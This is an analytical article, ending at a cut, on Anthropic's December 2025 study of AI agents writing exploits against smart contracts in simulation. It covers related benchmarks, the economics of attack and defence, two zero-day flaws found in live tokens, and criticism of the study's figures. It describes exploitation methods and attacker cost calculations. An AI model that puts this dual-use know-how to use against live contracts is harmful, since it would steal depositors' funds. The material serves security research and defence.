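# Anthropic's December 2025 study of AI agents exploiting smart contracts, and its case for AI defense

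## Smart contracts and AI attack tools before December 2025

On 1 December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of how much money AI agents could steal from smart contracts. AI agents are language models that can run programs and act on the results. Xiao, Killian and colleagues did the work in Anthropic's fellows program and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Working only on simulated blockchains, their agents took up to $4.6 million from contracts that thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, and found two previously unreported flaws in live contracts. The study measured results in money, while most earlier tests of AI hacking had counted solved tasks, and it called for defenders to adopt AI now.

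### How smart contracts hold money and lose it

A blockchain is a ledger with identical copies on many computers, and a smart contract is a program stored on it. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, a page in the Ethereum blockchain's documentation, a contract consists of code and data at a fixed address, has its own balance, and runs as programmed with no user in control. People use it by sending transactions that each specify a function and its inputs. Decentralized finance (DeFi) consists of trading, lending and similar services built with smart contracts. For instance, a lending contract automatically takes deposits, makes loans against collateral, and sells the collateral if its price falls too far.

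A flaw in a smart contract can let an attacker take money directly, because the program also holds the assets. In most other software, a flaw gives an attacker data or access to a system, which takes further work to turn into money. If a contract's code lets a stranger withdraw a million dollars, the withdrawal is as valid as any other transaction, and there is no bank to reverse it.

An attacker can also test an exploit before using it. The compiled code and balance of every contract are public, and many developers publish the readable source as well. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, point out that Ethereum's virtual machine is deterministic, meaning that the same transactions run from the same starting state always produce the same result. Anyone can therefore make a forked blockchain, a private copy of the chain's state at a chosen moment, and try transactions on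 it without touching real funds or alerting anyone. A sequence that makes $50,000 on the fork will make $50,000 on the real chain, unless other people's transactions have changed the relevant balances or prices in the meantime. Auditors and researchers can use the same method to measure how much money a flaw puts at risk without stealing anything.

Repair is harder because contracts on Ethereum are immutable by design. *Upgrading smart contracts*, another page of the same documentation, says this can make a vulnerable contract impossible to fix. Developers who want to be able to repair a contract have to plan for it beforehand, usually by splitting the program in two. One contract keeps the address and the funds, and passes each request to a second contract that holds the rules and that the developers can replace. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024), in *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable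 by Design*, examined more than 44 million Ethereum contracts and found that about 3% were upgradeable. This figure counts all contracts equally, regardless of how much money they hold, and a large exchange is more likely to have planned for repairs than an abandoned token. Some contracts instead have a pause switch, which stops withdrawals but doesn't fix the flaw.

The theft from Balancer, a trading service, on 3 November 2025 shows how these properties combine. Balancer keeps tokens in shared pools, and its contracts price each trade in whole numbers, so they often have to round the result. In one type of pool the code always rounded down, whichever side of the trade that favored. The error is far too small to matter on an ordinary trade, but it becomes a noticeable share of each trade when a pool's balances are tiny. An attacker exploited it repeatedly until the pools were empty. Brener,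 Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, put the loss at more than $120 million across Balancer and services that had copied its code. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives a total of over $125 million, of which about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

The mistake had been in public code since 2021. In *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits says it reported the same flaw in a related type of pool in October 2021. It could not work out whether anyone could profit from the flaw, so it marked the finding "undetermined severity". In 2022 the firm reviewed the pools that the thief later robbed, but the mathematical library was outside the agreed scope. Brener and colleagues note that four audit firms had worked on different parts of this version of Balancer. OpenZeppelin was also one of the four,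 so both accounts come from firms with a reputation to protect. SecurityWeek reported that the worst-hit pools were mostly older ones, which Balancer could no longer pause by the time of the theft.

In 2021 the auditors had found the rounding error but had no demonstration of an attack, so they could not say whether it was worth a cent or a hundred million dollars. By mid-2025 researchers were building AI agents to answer that kind of question by trying to write the exploit and running it.

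### A1 and its contemporaries

Before language models, the main automated tool for finding flaws in smart contracts was the fuzzer, which sends large numbers of generated inputs to a program and checks whether any of them break a rule. Fuzzers are fast, but they depend on hand-written rules of thumb about where to look. Language models read code more flexibly, but when researchers just asked them for flaws, they produced long lists of false alarms. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, released July 2025, revised January 2026) dealt with the false alarms by counting only attacks that made money when run.

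Their agent, A1, is a general-purpose language model with six tools. The first four collect and prepare information about a contract. One fetches its source code, following the link to the replaceable part if the contract is upgradeable. Another recovers the settings its developers chose at deployment, and a third reads its current state. The fourth removes comments and unused code, which could mislead the model. The fifth tool runs a proposed exploit on a forked blockchain, and the sixth converts any tokens the exploit obtained into the chain's own currency, so the result is a single number.

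The model studies the target, writes an exploit and is told whether the attempt made a profit, what each transaction did and why any failure occurred. It then tries again, up to five times. With this feedback, the success rate of OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest model in the test, rose from 14% of runs on the first attempt to 54% by the fifth. Three cheaper models finished between 15% and 18%.

Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice each on 36 past thefts from Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain. The 432 runs cost about $335 in model fees. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the 36 thefts, and the best exploits for those 26 totaled $9.33 million in simulated revenue before costs.

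A single incident, the 2021 theft from a service named Uranium, accounts for $8.59 million of that total, and five of the 26 successes took almost nothing. Uranium is also the clearest case of a model remembering a flaw instead of finding it by reasoning. To test for memory, the authors deleted every function from a contract and asked the models for the flaw. Given only Uranium's name and address, o3-pro still named the exact arithmetic mistake. In most of the eight incidents tested this way, the models failed without the code, so memory cannot explain every success. The five successes that o3-pro's training data should not cover are better evidence of reasoning. Together they were worth about $120,000, though two date from the month in which the data ends.

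A1 was compared with fuzzers on VERITE, a set of 27 thefts compiled by the developers of a fuzzer with the same name. A1 reproduced 17 (63%), and ItyFuzz, an older fuzzer, reproduced 10 (37%). The VERITE fuzzer scores 27 out of 27 only because its developers built the set from cases it had solved. A1's total combines the results of six models with two runs each, and all 17 thefts happened in 2023 or earlier, so the models' training data could have included accounts of them. These results show only that A1 was competitive with the fuzzers of its day.

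A1 succeeded in 40% of runs on access-control flaws, where a function that only the owner should use is open to everyone. It succeeded in only 12% of runs on flaws in how tokens and trading pools keep their accounts, which often take a delicate sequence of trades to exploit. *Prompt to Pwn* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study unconnected with Anthropic's, found much the same limit. The models it tested coped with flaws inside a single contract but did poorly when an attack ran across several. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, exploited 67% of a set of small, well-known example contracts. It succeeded on four of about 38 real thefts, and no other model succeeded on more than one. The Anthropic study also names Quimera, Gustavo Grieco's system for generating exploits against Ethereum contracts, as a similar effort.

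### How long a defender has

An AI scan helps a defender only if it finishes before the theft. To estimate how much time defenders usually have, Gervais and Zhou replayed known exploits against earlier states of the blockchain to find when each flaw first became exploitable. For 19 incidents, this gave them an attack window, the time from that point to the theft. They then randomly paired these windows with A1's running times, 100,000 times for each model.

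If the scan starts the moment the flaw appears, A1 finishes in time in 86–89% of the pairings. The abstract contrasts this with a success rate of 6–21% after a seven-day delay, but the lower range counts only cases where A1 also produces a working exploit. By that stricter measure, the models succeed only 14–47% of the time even with no delay, and a week's delay lowers o3-pro's success rate from 46.5% to 21%. Excluding cases where the model fails to produce an exploit, its chance of finishing in time falls from about 86% to about 39%.

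A week's delay still makes defenders miss more than half of what they would otherwise catch, and most of that loss comes on the first day. Running time matters little by comparison, since even o3-pro averaged only 34 minutes. However, the windows reflect how long attackers took to find these flaws between 2021 and 2025, presumably without agents like A1. The windows would presumably be shorter if attackers had such agents.

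### Who can afford to scan

Gervais and Zhou also found that when attackers and defenders both have A1, attackers break even at an exploit value of $6,000 and defenders at $60,000.

The calculation is short. Let ρ be the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, c the cost of a scan and V the value of an exploit. The authors take ρ = 0.1%, or one contract in a thousand, and c = $3 for everybody. Since both sides have the same tool, each wins the race to a given flaw half the time. An attacker who wins takes all of V, so the expected profit per scan is

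ρV/2 − c

and this reaches zero when V = 2c/ρ, which is 2 × $3 ÷ 0.001 = $6,000.

The defender in the model is an outsider who finds a flaw in somebody else's contract, reports it and collects a bounty. The authors set the bounty at a fraction b = 10% of the exploit value. The expected profit becomes

ρbV/2 − c

and the break-even point moves to 2c/(bρ), or $60,000.

The tenfold gap is therefore 1/b, and it comes entirely from the defender's smaller prize, since cost, speed and skill are assumed equal. The gap also compounds, because winnings can fund more scans. At these rates one find takes about 1,000 scans, or $3,000. A theft of $100,000 pays for about 33,000 further scans, while a $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that restoring the balance would require bounties close to the full value at risk, or defensive scanning that is ten times cheaper.

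If the defender owns the funds, finding the flaw first saves all of V, so b equals 1 and the break-even point drops to $6,000, the same as the attacker's. An owner who scans before deployment has no race to lose, so the factor of one half disappears from the formula and the break-even point falls to $3,000. The concern in the abstract about whether AI agents "inevitably favor exploitation over defense" therefore applies to freelance rescuers, not to developers checking their own code.

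Most projects fall between the two cases. The money in a DeFi contract usually belongs to its depositors, while the developers who can scan the contract earn a fee, so they may stand to lose much less than V. An owner who finds a flaw after deployment benefits only if they can pause the contract, replace its code or move the funds before someone else finds the flaw.

The dollar thresholds vary inversely with ρ, so if only one contract in 100,000 is exploitable, they rise to $600,000 and $6 million. The formula has no term for scans that miss a flaw, although o3-pro missed in nearly half its runs, or for the cost of people to check the results. The $3 figure is also low, since o3-pro's runs cost $3.59 on average. Corrections that apply equally to attackers and defenders raise both thresholds and leave the ratio at ten. Human checking may cost defenders more, because an attacker only needs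 to see that the exploit makes money on a fork, while a defender has to understand the flaw well enough to fix it.

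## How SCONE-bench measured theft in dollars

Gervais and Zhou used profit mainly to sort real flaws from false alarms. Xiao and colleagues, including the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, used it as the score. They argue that a sum of money is more informative to policymakers and engineers than a success rate. For most software, estimating such a sum would require guessing who uses the program and what repairs would cost, but for a smart contract, a test on a fork measures it directly.

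### The task

SCONE-bench (from "Smart CONtracts Exploitation") consists of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on the Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base blockchains. The contracts come from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of scripts that reproduce past thefts.

Some thefts don't depend on a flaw in the code, for example when someone steals a private key or tricks an employee. To exclude these, the researchers had three language models judge each case from the exploit script and web searches, and reviewed it by hand if the models disagreed. The same three models identified which contract contained the flaw, so an agent taking the test always starts at a contract that someone has already exploited.

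Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the blockchain as it stood at a fixed block. The agent's instructions include the contract's source code, its token balances and other stored values, and details of the exchanges where its tokens trade. The agent has a command line and a file editor. From the command line it can run Python, a standard toolkit for compiling contracts and sending transactions, and a program that finds the best route for swapping one token for another. It can test and rewrite its exploit any number of times within 60 minutes.

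The agent starts with 1,000,000 of the chain's native tokens (Ether or BNB) and passes if its final script increases that balance by at least 0.1 token. At 2025 prices, that minimum was worth a few hundred dollars in Ether or roughly a hundred in BNB, enough to rule out tiny profits from price differences between exchanges. The simulated revenue is the agent's gain multiplied by the token's exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

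Only native tokens count toward the score, so an agent that steals an obscure token has to sell it on the forked exchanges. Each sale pushes the price down, and the score includes that loss. This is more realistic than multiplying the number of stolen tokens by a listed price. The starting balance of a million Ether is less realistic. It was worth billions of dollars in 2025, so the agent never has to raise capital. Real attackers often use flash loans, which they borrow and repay within a single transaction, but they can't borrow more than the lenders hold.

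### Results and the knowledge cutoff

The study tested ten models, ranging from Llama 3 and GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave each eight attempts per contract (Best@8). Together the models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%, for $550.1 million in simulated revenue. A contract counts as exploited if any model succeeded in any attempt, so both totals draw on up to 80 attempts per contract.

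Many of these successes could come from memory. DefiHackLabs publishes working exploits, and Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, thinks most models have probably trained on them. Memory had already helped o3-pro with the Uranium theft. The $550.1 million is therefore poor evidence that the models can find flaws on their own.

The better evidence comes from 34 contracts that thieves robbed after 1 March 2025, the date first given as the latest knowledge cutoff of any model tested. Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them (56%). The best results for each contract add up to $4.6 million. The success rate is no lower than on the full set, which suggests the models did not depend mainly on remembering particular thefts. They could still have learned the general pattern of a flaw from older incidents, as Four Pillars points out.

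Anthropic later revised the figures for Opus 4.5. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025), a news report of 2 December, gives the original result, in which Opus 4.5 exploited 17 of 34 contracts, for $4.5 million. *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (skybrian, 2025), dated 5 December, includes a long extract with the same numbers. By 11 December the security writer Bruce Schneier was quoting a new version in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*. This version moves the cutoff for Opus 4.5 to June 2025 and leaves the other models at March. On the shorter list, Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts, for $3.7 million.

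March was too early for Opus 4.5, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, published a week before the study, states that the training data included public internet pages up to May 2025.

The correction lowered Opus 4.5's revenue but raised its success rate from 50% to 65%. If the runs were the same, Opus 4.5 had succeeded on only four of the 14 dropped contracts. A model that relied on memory should have done better on those older thefts, so the correction gives no sign of contamination, though 14 contracts are too few to rule it out. Most of the lost $0.8 million was probably from WebKeyDAO, a contract robbed in March 2025. Sonnet 4.5 had also exploited WebKeyDAO, so that contract still counted toward the combined total, which stayed at $4.6 million.

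Even the June cutoff may leave some overlap. Anthropic gives its models a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and a later date when the training data ends. Its documentation page *Claude Opus 4.5* lists these dates as May and August 2025. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic lists January and July 2025, so that model's training data runs four months or more past the study's March cutoff. A model's knowledge is usually thinner for the last months before its data ends, but the data could still include a published exploit from those months.

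A later benchmark, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much this matters. It tested newer models on 541 thefts from the same collection. Agents scored 12 to 16 percentage points lower on thefts from 2025 or later when they had to name the type of flaw and the faulty function, but only 2 to 6 points lower when they had to write an exploit. Huang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that public write-ups help a model recognize a flaw more than they help it write new working code.

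However, in their exploit task, the agent was told which function was faulty and how, while an agent in SCONE-bench has to find that out. Memory could therefore help more in SCONE-bench than the gap of 2 to 6 points suggests. Huang and colleagues also treat everything from January 2025 onward as unseen, although even the older Opus 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to May of that year. Splitting the data at each model's actual knowledge cutoff might show a larger gap.

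### What the dollar score rewards

Xiao and colleagues prefer revenue to success rate because attackers care about how much they can take, regardless of the number or difficulty of the flaws. A success rate also counts every success equally, however much was stolen. In their example, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited a contract called FPC, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it looked for every place where the flaw could be used, such as all the trading pools that held the vulnerable token, instead of stopping after one.

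That is a real difference in ability, and a pass/fail score would not show it. But FPC also accounts for $3.5 million of the $3.7 million in Opus 4.5's revised score, while the other 12 successes total roughly $200,000. FPC and WebKeyDAO make up 92% of the combined $4.6 million, and the remaining 17 contracts total about $400,000, an average of about $23,000 each. An agent that exploited all 17 but missed those two would score far lower in dollars than one that exploited only FPC.

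Such extremes are normal for this kind of crime. In the collection that Huang and colleagues assembled, the median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The largest, at $513 million, makes up almost half of the total. Four Pillars finds the revenue in the Anthropic study unimpressive. It cites an average loss of $3.25 million per theft through contract flaws in 2024, while 17 successes by Opus 4.5 brought in less than $5 million altogether. The comparison is a little unfair, because a few huge thefts pull the average far above the typical theft.

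A large theft is not necessarily good evidence of skill, because richer contracts do not seem to be harder to break. Xiao and colleagues compared the amounts stolen from 48 contracts in 2025 with several measures of the code's complexity, including its length and how deeply its conditions were nested. The correlations were between −0.02 and −0.10, practically zero. The time between a contract's deployment and the theft did not predict the amount either. Thieves took $9.6 million from one contract within about two and a half hours of its deployment. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the size of a theft depends mainly on how much the contract held at the time.

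The dollar score depends on both the agent's skill and the balances of the contracts on the list. The balances matter less when two agents attempt the same contracts, though one contract with a large balance can still decide the ranking. They matter a great deal when the lists differ, as they have between Opus 4.5 and the other models since the revision.

Huang and colleagues use a different score. They divide an agent's profit on each contract by what the real thief made, cap the result at 1 and take the average, so that every theft has equal weight. They also report the total in dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.43 and took $25.3 million over 200 cases, while GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, averaged 0.25 but took $35.0 million. GLM-5.1 is more dangerous when measured in dollars, but GPT-5.4 would do better on average against a contract picked at random.

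The capped score also has a drawback, since an agent that drained every affected pool would score no higher than one that took only as much as the original thief. Reporting both numbers, as Huang and colleagues do, seems best. Xiao and colleagues publish success rates and acknowledge that a few outliers dominate the revenue, but their headline and main chart use dollars.

### Doubling every 1.3 months

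According to Xiao and colleagues, revenue on the 2025 contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. They fitted this trend to the models' results by release date, but their endpoints allow a rough check. Revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, a factor of 920. That is just under ten doublings (2^10 is 1,024), which would take almost 13 months at 1.3 months each.

Most of the money at the upper end comes from two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO. Leaving out FPC lowers the total to about $1.1 million and raises the doubling time to about 1.6 months. Without either contract, revenue grows from $5,000 to about $400,000, doubling about every two months. Growth is still very fast, but the exact rate depends on which contracts thieves happened to rob in 2025.

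The chart's 90% confidence band does not capture this uncertainty. The band comes from repeatedly drawing random samples from the models' results and refitting the trend each time, which shows how much the trend depends on the choice of models. The contracts were not resampled, so every version of the trend includes FPC.

About half of the growth in revenue came from exploiting more contracts and half from taking more money per contract. The share of contracts exploited rose from 2% to 56%, nearly five doublings, and it cannot double again because that would exceed 100%. Any further doublings of revenue on the same list would have to come mostly from larger thefts, which are also limited by the assets available. The researchers expect the trend to level off. A new list of contracts would change these limits, but a rise in revenue may then partly reflect richer targets.

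The figure is also slightly uncertain. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic post that reran the benchmark on newer thefts, gives the original doubling time as 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5.

### Whether $4.6 million is a lower bound

Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million "a concrete lower bound" for the economic harm these capabilities could enable. This is reasonable as a measure of what the agents can do when given a vulnerable contract. The agents had an hour per attempt and general-purpose tools, and their exploits worked against copies of real contracts with real balances. Four Pillars expects that experienced hackers working with a model would achieve much more, because they could follow up on partial clues and correct its mistakes.

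The figure is harder to defend as a measure of harm. Human thieves had already robbed all of these contracts, so an AI attacker would have had to get there first, and would mostly have taken money the owners were about to lose anyway. A fork also has no rival attackers and no owner who might notice the theft and pause the contract. The study describes Opus 4.5's revenue as an estimate of what agents could have stolen if somebody had pointed them at these contracts throughout 2025, but Opus 4.5 only came out on 24 November.

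That conditional estimate leaves out the cost of searching, since an attacker doesn't know in advance which contracts are vulnerable and has to pay for all the scans that find nothing. Xiao and colleagues say they cannot calculate a profit for the full benchmark because they selected contracts already known to be vulnerable. The same limit applies to the 34 later contracts, and to the researchers' claim that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. That claim rests on agents succeeding in 19 of 34 catalogued thefts, all from March or later. They had excluded stolen keys and similar cases, and had told the agents where to look.

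Gervais and Zhou assumed that one contract in a thousand is exploitable and that each scan costs $3. At those rates, an attacker would have to scan roughly 20,000 contracts to find the 20 on Opus 4.5's list. Eight attempts at each would cost about $480,000, against revenue of $3.7 million. But without FPC the revenue would be only about $200,000, and the attacker would lose money. If only one contract in 100,000 is exploitable, the search would cost about $48 million, far more than the revenue even with FPC.

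A list of past thefts doesn't show how rare exploitable contracts are. To measure profit as well as revenue, Xiao and colleagues also ran two of their agents on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws.

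## The search for unknown flaws, its cost, and the case for AI defense

### Two flaws in 2,849 contracts

The contracts came from Binance Smart Chain, where developers deployed 9,437,874 contracts between 1 April and 1 October 2025. Of these, 73,542 followed ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens. About 39,000 of the tokens had traded at least once in September, and 23,500 of those had readable source code on BscScan, a public site for looking up contracts. The last filter required at least $1,000 of liquidity, meaning the assets in exchanges against which a token can be sold. On 3 October, the day of the test, 2,849 tokens met that requirement.

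These filters removed 99.97% of the contracts at almost no cost, but they also limit what the result covers. They excluded older contracts, as well as most lending and trading services, because those are not tokens. They also excluded contracts without published source code, which made up 21% of the robbed contracts in the collection of thefts that Huang and colleagues assembled.

Xiao and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 one attempt at each contract (Best@1). Opus 4.5 was not yet available. Both models found the same two zero-days, flaws that nobody had publicly reported, and their exploits took $3,694 in simulation. This went a step beyond A1. When asked whether A1 had found any zero-days, Zhou said, "No zero-days for this paper (yet)," according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

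One of the flawed contracts was a token that pays its existing holders a share of every transaction. Its developers had added a public calculator to let users estimate their rewards. On Ethereum-style blockchains, a function can change stored data unless the developer marks it as read-only, and the developers forgot to do this. As a result, each use of the calculator credited the caller with extra tokens. The agent sold these tokens for about $2,500. In June, when the token's liquidity peaked, the flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000.

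The other contract let anyone launch a new token with one click. It collected trading fees on each token and was supposed to share them with a recipient chosen by the token's creator. If the creator had not chosen anyone, the contract accepted any address given by the person making the withdrawal, so a stranger could collect the fees.

The researchers wrote to the reward token's developers, using contact details in the source code, and got no answer. They then began planning a rescue with SEAL, a group of crypto security specialists. Before they had finished, an anonymous white-hat, a hacker working for the owners' benefit, recovered all the money at risk and returned it. The researchers found no way to contact the token launcher's developer. Four days after the agents discovered the launcher's flaw, a thief who had found it independently took about $1,000. The flaw had yielded about $1,200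 in the simulation (the $3,694 total minus the $2,500), so the simulation gave a realistic estimate of the loss.

Both flaws were elementary. A security researcher quoted by Gizmodo, a technology news site, called the findings trivial and the study part of an "AI marketing circus". "Trivial" is a fair description of the flaws, and nothing in this scan shows that the agents could have found a subtle mistake like Balancer's rounding error. But elementary mistakes also lose money, and these two had survived in public code. The scan is evidence that agents can cheaply check thousands of neglected contracts for simple mistakes.

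### What it costs to find a flaw

Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476 in model fees, or $1.22 per contract. The scan found two flaws, at an average cost of $1,738 per flaw. The average exploit brought in $1,847, for a net profit of $109 per flaw, or $218 for the whole scan. Xiao and colleagues based these figures on GPT-5 because it was cheaper to run than Sonnet 4.5. A scan costing 7% more would have lost money on the same two flaws, so the Sonnet 4.5 scan probably did.

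Without a rival, Gervais and Zhou's formula for an attacker's profit becomes hV − c, where h is the share of runs that produce an exploit, V is the average value of an exploit, and c is the cost of a run. The attacker breaks even when V equals c/h. Here c is $1.22 and h is 2 in 2,849, or about 0.07%, so the break-even value is about $1,738. This equals the cost per flaw found, because the value of the exploits must also cover the cost of the runs that found nothing.

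Gervais and Zhou had assumed that one contract in a thousand is exploitable, and the scan suggests this was close, at least for small tokens. Their $6,000 threshold for attackers is higher mainly because they assumed that each scan costs $3 and that a rival wins half the time. The table shows how changing such assumptions affects the break-even value, with amounts above $100 rounded to the nearest $10.

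| Scenario | Cost per run | Runs per flaw won | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 scan as performed | $1.22 | 1,425 | $1,740 |
| Filter removes half the contracts but no exploitable ones | $1.22 | 712 | $870 |
| Every run uses 22% fewer tokens | $0.95 | 1,425 | $1,360 |
| Every run uses 70.2% fewer tokens | $0.36 | 1,425 | $520 |
| A rival takes half the finds first | $1.22 | 2,849 | $3,480 |

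Xiao and colleagues call their costs a rough upper bound, because an attacker could use compiled code and deployment history to skip more of the unpromising contracts. More capable models would also succeed on contracts where current ones fail, and both changes raise h.

The profit is too small to mean much. Without the token launcher, the scan would have lost about $1,000, and with the reward token at its June liquidity, it would have made almost $17,000. The rate h is also very uncertain because it is estimated from only two finds. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one in 12,000 to one in 400, so the break-even value could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,000.

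The $109 profit is revenue minus model fees. It leaves out the work of building the agent and, for a real thief, the cost of laundering the money and the risk of arrest. It also depends on nobody else exploiting the flaws first, although other people found both at about the same time. If a rival had taken half the value, the scan would have lost about $1,600.

A thief can lose the money even after sending the exploit. Other users can often see a transaction before the blockchain executes it, copy it, and pay to go first. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (2023) examined 431 million Ethereum transactions and found about 44,000 that a rival could have profitably copied with hardly any changes. The paper's tool also succeeded on about 26,000 transactions by writing replacements for the contracts the original sender had used.

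In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine (2025) was amused at how closely the revenue matched the cost. In a passage that skybrian reproduces, he infers that a more intense effort could find exploits too complicated for this project. That is plausible, but eight attempts per contract would have cost about $27,800, and revenue would have had to grow more than sevenfold to cover that. On the benchmark of known thefts, Xiao and colleagues found that extra attempts helped recent models less than models from a year earlier.

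### Fewer tokens per exploit

Model fees depend on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, a span of four model generations and just under six months. If the price per token stays the same, an attacker can make about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money.

The chart's caption gives the overall fall as 65.8%, which would mean 2.9 times as many exploits. The difference may be between a median and an average. The caption also gives an average fall of 22% per generation, from which Xiao and colleagues conclude that costs drop by roughly 22% every two months. They seem to have divided 65.8% by the three steps between four generations. But percentages compound, so three successive falls of 22% come to only 53%. A total fall of 65.8% requires about 30% per step,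 so on these data the 22% understates the pace.

These percentages count the tokens in successful attempts on contracts known to be vulnerable, so they don't measure the cost of a search. In the GPT-5 scan, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing. A newer model may write an exploit in a third of the tokens and still take just as long to give up on a sound contract. The 70.2% row in the table therefore describes what would happen if failed runs became equally efficient, which Xiao and colleagues did not measure.

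### The argument for AI defense

As scans get cheaper and agents improve, Xiao and colleagues expect attackers to find flaws sooner after a contract is deployed, leaving developers less time to repair them. They expect the same for other software, because skills such as long-horizon reasoning and boundary analysis are not specific to blockchains. Open-source code would be exposed first, and proprietary code later as agents get better at reverse engineering. Xiao and colleagues conclude that "now is the time to adopt AI for defense", since the agents that exploit flaws can also fix them.

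The prediction that the interval between deployment and theft will shrink is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether this is already happening. The two flaws give mixed evidence. The reward token was still intact in October, more than three months after its flaw had been worth nearly $19,000, so apparently nobody was checking such tokens thoroughly over the summer. But in the autumn, other people found both flaws soon after the agents did.

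These cases also show that finding a flaw may help little once a contract is live. The researchers knew about the token launcher's flaw four days before the theft but could not prevent it. They had nobody to warn, and they never ran exploits on a live blockchain, so they could not move the money to safety. Faster AI would have found the flaw earlier without solving either problem. The reward token's holders got their money back because a stranger was able and willing to take it and return it.

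The case for scanning before deployment is much stronger. At the hit rate in this study, one GPT-5 run is worth its $1.22 for any developer who expects a flaw to put more than $1,738 at risk. The developer can also search far more deeply than a thief who has to cover thousands of contracts. Eight attempts at one contract cost about $10, and $1,000 pays for about 800. Attackers can narrow this gap by concentrating on the contracts that hold the most money, but the developers of those contracts can also best afford to scan them. Freelancers are in a worse position, because a 10% bounty on the average flaw here would have been $185, about a tenth of the cost of finding it, and neither developer was available to pay it.

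Xiao and colleagues present scanning contracts before deployment as one of SCONE-bench's main uses. An undeployed contract has no balances or trading pools, so the developer has to create realistic ones on the fork. A clean result is only as reliable as the model that produced it. If the contract can't be changed, an attacker can wait for a better model to find flaws the scan missed. Repeating the scan each year helps only if the owners can still act on what it finds.

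The study doesn't test the claim that the same agents can fix flaws. SCONE-bench scores only theft, as Huang and colleagues point out, so an agent can pass without proposing a repair. Unlike an exploit, a repair has to stop the attack and leave every legitimate use intact. *BountyBench* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, offers some support for the claim in ordinary software. It drew on 25 open-source projects and 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties, and two coding agents did better at patching a given flaw than at exploiting one. On smart contracts, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested mostly did worse at patching than at exploiting. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts in their collection were upgradeable, so most could not have been patched once deployed.

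Anthropic also did not test its claim that the attacking skills carry over to other software, but later results support it. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, scored highest on an updated SCONE-bench and on two benchmarks of ordinary software, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. If the skills do carry over, the advice to defenders is more useful outside blockchains, where developers can usually patch a program after release and thefts rarely happen in a single transaction.

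### Schneier's objection

Schneier introduced the study on his blog by repeating an old complaint, that smart contracts are a "dumb idea" because "a human process is actually a security feature". On this view, the weakness is letting code move money with no person involved, and better tools for checking the code don't change that. One of his readers added that the researchers were proposing more automation to solve problems that automation had caused.

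The token launcher is a good example for Schneier's argument. A clerk paying out fees would probably have asked why a stranger was collecting them, and a bank might have reversed the payment afterward. But human control can also fail when keys are stolen or employees are tricked, as in the thefts that SCONE-bench left out. Many people also use smart contracts because they don't want to trust an operator, and an owner who can replace a contract's code to fix a flaw can usually replace it to take the deposits.

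Partial measures are possible, such as a delay on large withdrawals or a pause switch that several people control. These would also make AI defense more effective, because a warning is useful only if somebody has the time and power to act on it. Schneier's objection therefore weakens the advice to adopt AI mainly when no other measure is recommended with it, as in the study's conclusion.

### Publishing the benchmark

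Thieves can also use a tool built to help defenders test contracts. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged this but published the benchmark anyway, arguing that attackers already have strong financial reasons to build such tools themselves, and that defenders should be able to find and fix flaws first. This argument is convincing for the list of contracts, since DefiHackLabs had already published working exploits for them. Publishing the harness, the software that sets up the fork and runs the agent, is harder to justify because it saves work for both attackers and defenders.

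In December 2025 the researchers promised to release the full harness "in the coming weeks". Cheng and colleagues announced its release on 22 May 2026, more than five months later, and gave no reason for the delay. Until then, developers who wanted to follow the advice to adopt AI at once had to build their own setup or use someone else's.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice, because it sells the models that defenders would use. By May 2026 it was running Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and a Cyber Verification Program, which let it block suspected attackers more aggressively without cutting off legitimate security work. However, the study also tested a rival's model, OpenAI's GPT-5, which found the same two flaws as Sonnet 4.5 for less money. Xiao and colleagues based their cost figures on GPT-5 and reported a profit small enough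 for critics to mock.

A stronger model might find many more flaws in the same kind of scan, which would lower the break-even value. In May 2026 Anthropic declined to tell the Miami Herald whether it had repeated the experiment with Mythos. The results that Cheng and colleagues published that month came from known thefts, not from a new search of live contracts.

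## Later tests and recorded thefts in 2026

### EVMbench and its critics

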